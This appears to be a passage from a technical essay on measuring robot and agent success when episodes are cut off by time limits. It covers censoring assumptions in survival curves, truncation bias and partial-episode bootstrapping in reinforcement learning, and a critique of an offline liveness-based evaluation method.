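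The paper also gives completion rates at five-minute intervals, which are points on the time-to-success curve. Over all 25 settings, ACAP is never behind the single agent. But on the eight tasks that need close cooperation between the arms, the single agent's completion rate is 31% to ACAP's 25% at 10 minutes, and 56% to ACAP's 69% at 15 minutes. With so few runs, the single agent's early lead could be chance, but a study with a 10-minute limit would have shown it ahead on these tasks.

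### When stopping depends on prospects

Kaplan–Meier assumes that episodes are stopped for reasons unrelated to their prospects, so those stopped at a given moment have the same chances of later success as those that continue. Kubota and colleagues state this as requiring that the true event time and the censoring time be independent among cases with the same recorded circumstances. A common time limit, a power cut, and a lab booking that ends at a time fixed in advance all satisfy this assumption.

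The assumption fails when an operator watches the robot and stops runs that look hopeless. In the ten-episode example, suppose the operator stopped three runs at 30 seconds because the robot was stuck. If those three would never have succeeded, they should have infinite times, and the estimate is 44% instead of 68%. Treating the stops as unrelated to the outcome discards the information in the operator's judgement. Automatic rules can cause the same bias. *WORLDBENCH*, for example, ends a run after five identical actions, and a token limit will tend to stop agents that are struggling and writing a lot.

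The estimate will instead be too low if an operator saves time by stopping runs that are clearly about to succeed. We can't tell from the records alone whether the estimate is too high or too low, because nobody observed the episodes after they stopped. Without the assumption, the ten episodes show only that the success rate at 90 seconds would have been between 40% and 90%. This is another reason to log why each episode stopped.

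PhAIL probably violates the assumption even when no operator is involved. Times within one episode are strongly correlated (0.66 to 0.71), and an episode that is slow on its first items leaves less time for the next, so slow attempts are more likely to be cut early. For example, suppose each episode has two items and lasts at most 60 seconds. In half the episodes the robot needs 10 seconds per item, and in the other half it needs 55. A fast episode yields two times of 10 seconds, and a slow one yields a time of 55 seconds and an attempt cut after 5. At the 10-second mark, the cut attempt has already dropped out of the count, and two of the remaining three succeed. The estimated share of items that take 10 seconds is therefore 67%, but the true share is 50%.

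Arkhangelskiy resamples whole episodes to calculate margins of error. The margins therefore account for the correlation, but the curve is still biased. The size of the bias in PhAIL is unknown, as is whether it affects some policies more than others.

Evaluators can sometimes correct the problem by using the recorded circumstances of each run. Suppose half of all runs would still be unfinished at 60 seconds, but unrelated stops have ended 20% of runs by then. Only 40% are still going, and dividing by the 80% chance of not being stopped recovers the 50%. Kubota and colleagues make this correction separately for cases with different circumstances. If operators stop difficult tasks more often, the evaluator can use a different chance of being stopped for each task. The method can't correct for a reason that nobody recorded, such as the operator's impression that the robot was stuck. It also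 becomes unreliable when most runs are stopped, because each remaining run must then represent many others.

### The share that would never succeed

Even a perfectly accurate curve up to the cutoff does not determine the eventual success rate. A's curve is flat at 60% from 28 to 90 seconds. Suppose each of A's four unfinished episodes had a 0.1% chance of succeeding in each second after the 28th. All four would eventually succeed, but the chance of seeing no success between 28 and 90 seconds would still be about 78%. The record therefore fits an eventual rate of 100% almost as well as one of 60%.

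More episodes would rule out that particular chance per second but not a smaller one. Any curve that ends at the cutoff can continue to any final level between its last value and 100%. Choosing a final level requires an assumption about the tail, the part of the curve after the cutoff. An evaluator might assume that every eventual success happens within 90 seconds, which would make A's rate 60%. Or the evaluator might fit a mathematical curve to the observed times and extend it, but then the answer depends on the type of curve. Medical statisticians face the same choice when they estimate what share of patients a treatment has cured.

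Irreparable failures narrow the range of possible success rates without any assumption about the tail. If the robot knocked the object off the table in two of A's four unfinished episodes and was still trying in the other two, continuing A's ten episodes would give a success rate between 60% and 80%.

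## Estimating what would have happened after the cut

A time-to-success curve stops at the cutoff because it uses only the times at which episodes succeeded. The state in which an episode stopped is further evidence of whether it would have succeeded. For example, a robot carrying a bowl towards a plate when time runs out is more likely to succeed than one that has just dropped the bowl. Reinforcement-learning researchers can turn such a state into an estimate, because their algorithms have to estimate what would have come next whenever a training episode reaches its time limit.

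### Two targets for the last step

Many learning algorithms keep a value function V, which estimates how much reward the agent will collect from each state onwards. Later rewards usually count for less: the algorithm multiplies a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. After each step from a state s to a state s′ with reward r, it moves V(s) towards a target, which is

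- r, if the episode terminated at s′;
- r + γV(s′), otherwise, even if the time limit truncated the episode at s′.

The future is worth zero after a termination because no more reward can follow. If the episode was truncated instead, more reward could have followed, so the algorithm uses its own estimate V(s′) in place of the unobserved rewards. Researchers call this bootstrapping, which means using one estimate to improve another.

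Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright, never falls, and has γ = 0.99. The true value of standing is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. At the time limit the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, but an algorithm that treats the time-out as a fall uses a target of 1. If episodes last 100 steps and every upright state looks the same, only one update in a hundred makes this mistake, but the estimate still settles at about 50, half the true value. This error, called truncation bias, comes from assuming that the robot would have earned no reward after the cut.

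### Partial-episode bootstrapping

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues introduced the remedy of bootstrapping at time limits, which they named partial-episode bootstrapping. It is meant for tasks with no time limit of their own.

They illustrated the difference with a small grid. Reaching one corner gave a reward of 50, and reaching the opposite corner gave 20. Each move had a penalty of 1, and staying put had none. Each episode started in a random cell and lasted at most three steps. A standard agent, which treated time-outs as terminations, learned to head for the nearest goal even when it could not get there in time. An agent that received the remaining time as an input learned to stay put in those cases. The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping learned to head for the 50-point corner from every cell, which is the best policy without a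 time limit.

A cell next to the larger goal is worth 49. With bootstrapping, a cell two moves away is worth −1 + 0.99 × 49, or about 47.5. By Pardo and colleagues' formula, the standard agent learns a value of only about 31.3 for that cell, because a third of its updates there treat the episode as over for good. Bootstrapping can also join short episodes into longer routes. If one episode ends in a cell from which another episode reached the goal, the last update in the first episode includes that cell's value.

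Pardo and colleagues then tested simulated robots for much longer than they had trained them. A one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker trained in episodes of 300 steps and were tested in episodes of up to a million. In another task, a ball had to push a cube to a target, which then moved elsewhere. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, while test episodes lasted 1,000. In all three tasks, partial-episode bootstrapping clearly beat the standard algorithm.

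For the hopper and walker, the published score is a discounted sum of rewards. With γ = 0.99, about 99% of its weight falls on the first 460 steps, so it barely measures the rest of the million steps. A hopper trained in episodes of only 200 steps went on to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours, which is better evidence of lasting success. By contrast, a hopper trained with information about its 300-step limit learned to dive forward at the end, which gained distance but would have ended in a fall if the episode had continued.

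In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) repeated the comparison with a different learning algorithm and ran each experiment ten times. Bootstrapping at the time limit helped most for two simulated robots that often reached the limit.

The method depends on good estimates for the states where episodes stop. Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from widely varied states, because short episodes from a single starting point may never reach much of the environment. An evaluator who wants to estimate what happens after the cut likewise needs some recorded episodes that start in, or reach early, states like those where others ran out of time.

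### How current libraries handle time limits

Gymnasium's separate flags let an algorithm bootstrap at the right steps. Farama Foundation's tutorial multiplies the next state's value by (1 − terminated), so that only a termination sets it to zero. The common mistake was to use (1 − done), which also sets it to zero at a time-out. Farama Foundation explains that the developers deliberately chose an interface that broke old programs, because a compatible one would have let incorrect programs keep running without any error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction between termination and time-out the most consequential of the implementation details it discusses.

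Separate flags are not always enough, because simulators that run thousands of robots at once often reset a robot as soon as its episode ends and return the first state of the next episode. An algorithm that bootstraps from that state estimates the future of the wrong episode. *Bridging the Gap* (Sabatini, Li and Hutter, 2026) fixes this for Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that reuses old recordings many times. The fix stores the state from just before the reset and recomputes its value at every reuse, since an estimate saved at recording time would go out of date. With this fix, the algorithm matched the standard method for training legged robots, but the paper also used better-calibrated exploration and targets that span several steps, so the result does not isolate the effect of the time-out fix.

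Software libraries still vary in their support for these estimates. Schwarke, Mittal and colleagues (2025) report in *RSL-RL* that the robotics library Sabatini and colleagues extended already handled time-outs in its standard algorithm. The library described in *rl-triton* (Zehnder, 2026) lets the user supply a value for the state at each truncation. Zehnder reports that the corresponding routine in PufferLib 3.0, a library built for speed, has a single "done" flag and no way to supply such a value.

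### Recorded robot episodes as a liveness problem

An evaluator could use the same idea to assess a finished policy by estimating the value of the states in its recorded episodes. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (Wang, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) does this for robots that handle objects. It assumes the evaluator has only the recordings and knows whether each episode reached the goal or timed out.

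In their value function, lower numbers are better. A label l(s) is −1 if s is a goal state and 1 if it is not. The value of a state s followed by s′ is

V(s) = (1 − γ) + γ min(l(s), V(s′)),

and they set the value of the goal itself to −1. One step before the goal, the value is (1 − γ) + γ(−1) = 1 − 2γ. Two steps before, it is (1 − γ) + γ(1 − 2γ) = 1 − 2γ². Each further step back multiplies the last term by another γ, so the value k steps before the goal is

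V = 1 − 2γ^k.

With γ = 0.99 and k = 50, γ^k is about 0.605 and the value is about −0.21. The value rises towards 1 as the goal gets further away, and a value of 1 means the robot will never reach it. An evaluator can invert the formula to convert a value into a number of steps.

So far, the liveness formulation adds little to ordinary reinforcement learning. No value exceeds 1, so the minimum has no effect at a non-goal state, and V equals 1 − 2U, where U is the ordinary discounted value of a reward of 1 at the goal. The bias remains because a timed-out episode that shares no state with a successful one gets a value of 1 throughout, as if the robot could never have succeeded.

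### Credit from shared states

The method is meant to remove the bias in two stages. The first stage computes values from the successful episodes alone and gives every other state a value of 1. The second stage replaces the labels l(s) with these values and applies the formula to all episodes, including those that timed out.

Suppose a timed-out episode has six states, and its third state also appears in a successful episode, 50 steps before the goal. The first stage gives that state a value of −0.21. The second stage keeps −0.21 because it is smaller than the 1 that comes from the next state, and the formula then passes the credit back to the earlier states.

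| State in the timed-out episode | 1 | 2 | 3 (shared) | 4 | 5 | 6 (cut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value without the second stage | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value with the second stage | −0.17 | −0.19 | −0.20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The credit moves only backwards. The episode's early states now look promising, but the state at the cut keeps a value of 1 unless it also resembles a state from a successful episode. The state at the cut matters most for estimating what would have happened afterward.

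The first stage also doesn't account for how often the robot fails. Suppose every episode starts in the same state and every success takes 100 steps. The starting state then gets a value of about 0.27 whether the policy succeeded in 99 episodes out of 100 or in only one. The value reflects how far away success is when the policy succeeds, so it is useful for tracking progress but is not a success rate.

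The theory's definition of value also assumes that a longer episode would bring the robot no closer to the goal. This is harmless for an episode that reached the goal, but for one that timed out, the same assumption causes truncation bias. The second stage gives timed-out episodes credit, which is in tension with that assumption. Wang and colleagues prove that their undiscounted formula errs on the side of pessimism and that the discounted one converges to a single answer, but neither proof shows that the credit matches what longer episodes would have achieved.

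### Three experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the method on two simulated benchmark tasks and one real-world task. In a LIBERO task, the vision-language-action model π0 had 250 steps to put a bowl on a plate. In Robomimic's Square task, a policy had 200 steps to fit a square nut onto a peg. In the real-world task, a person operating a robot arm had 300 steps to fold a towel. The training data contained 200 episodes for each simulated task and 150 for the towel task, half of them successful and half timed out.

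The experiments compared the full method with a version without the second stage and with three standard methods. Temporal-difference learning updates the estimate at each step using the estimate at the next. Monte Carlo learns from the total reward of whole episodes, and its distributional version predicts a distribution of totals instead of an average.

The success score is the share of frames in successful episodes where the predicted number of steps to the goal was less than the episode's actual length. It counts only frames from the final stretch, after any setbacks. The failure score is the share of frames in timed-out episodes where the prediction exceeded a typical task length, which is 200 steps for LIBERO and 100 for the others. Each cell gives the success score, then the failure score.

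| Method | LIBERO | Square | Towel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 98% / 92% | 73% / 89% | 64% / 92% |
| Without second stage | 84% / 98% | 63% / 92% | 30% / 97% |
| Temporal-difference | 77% / 100% | 59% / 93% | 24% / 6% |
| Monte Carlo | 70% / 100% | 56% / 93% | 20% / 99% |
| Distributional Monte Carlo | 67% / 97% | 52% / 92% | 24% / 95% |

The second stage raises the success score by 10 to 34 percentage points and lowers the failure score by 3 to 5. The gain is largest for the towel, where the operator often lost the cloth and tried again. It is smallest for Square, where the policy did not recover after dropping the nut.

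Wang and colleagues conclude that their method substantially reduces truncation bias, but neither score measures that bias directly. Nobody continued the timed-out episodes to see which would have succeeded. If a robot was ten steps from the goal when time ran out, a correct prediction would lower the failure score. Optimism of any kind raises the success score, and a method that always predicted success on the next step would get close to 100%. The results are what one would expect if the second stage removed truncation bias, but a general shift towards optimism could produce much of the same pattern.

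The two simulated tasks allow a much better test. The researchers could save the state at each time-out, let the policy continue for a few hundred more steps, and compare the predictions with what happened.

### Similar states and endless loops

The six-state example assumes that two episodes can contain exactly the same state, which never happens with camera images. In practice, a neural network predicts the values from images and, in the simulated tasks, the robot's own position readings. The method relies on the network to give similar inputs similar values. It sets no threshold for how similar two states must be, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the estimates too optimistic.

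Similarity is a particular problem in Square, where successful and timed-out episodes often look identical until something goes wrong. On the towel task, the researchers tried three image encoders, the networks that turn pictures into numbers. Success scores ranged from 64% to 69% and failure scores from 91% to 92%, so the choice of encoder matters little, though all three could be confusing the same states.

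The estimate can mislead when a policy is stuck in a loop near success. Suppose a robot picks up a bowl, drops it and tries again every 60 steps until time runs out. In successful episodes, a robot holding the bowl is 40 steps from the goal. If the network matches these states perfectly and γ is 0.99, each grasp in the loop gets a value of about −0.32. A state 59 steps before the next grasp gets 0.27, which converts to success in 100 steps. The estimate is just as favourable on the tenth round as on the first.

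This credit is sometimes deserved. If the full state during a grasp were the same as in a successful episode, the policy would have the same chance of success from it, and a robot that kept returning to that state would eventually succeed with probability 1. The credit is wrong when the matched states differ in an important way, for example when a grip looks firm but is too weak to hold the bowl. A benchmark that used these estimates as scores would therefore favour policies whose failures look like successes.

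The problem would be worse for language-model agents whose full state never repeats, because any credit would depend entirely on which histories the evaluator's network treats as the same.

### An estimate is not a verdict

Even an accurate discounted value doesn't give the probability of eventual success, because it combines that probability with the time success takes. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for success, a value of about 0.5 fits both a robot that is certain to succeed in 69 steps and one that has an even chance of succeeding on the next step and will otherwise never succeed. Only the first robot is certain to meet an obligation to finish.

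Setting γ to 1 would remove the effect of time, but it can leave the value undetermined. If the only reward is at the goal and a robot stays in one non-goal state forever, that state's value V only has to satisfy V = V, which any number does. With γ = 0.99, the equation is V = 0.99V, and the only solution is zero, the correct value for a robot that never succeeds.

An evaluator who wants a probability could instead train a model to predict success within a longer limit, and check its predictions by continuing a random sample of the cut episodes. Suppose 60 of a policy's 100 episodes succeed and 40 reach the limit, and the model predicts an average 25% chance of success for those 40. If the model is well calibrated, about ten more would have succeeded, so the estimated success rate under the longer limit is 70%.

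That estimate describes the policy and doesn't identify which ten episodes would have succeeded. Under LTL3, all 40 cut-off episodes remain inconclusive on finish, even if the model gives some of them a probability of success close to 1. The evaluator should therefore publish the 60 observed successes and the 70% estimate separately. The estimate also requires a sample with successes and time-outs in their natural proportions. Wang and colleagues chose equal numbers of each, which suits their comparison of methods but doesn't show how often each policy succeeds.
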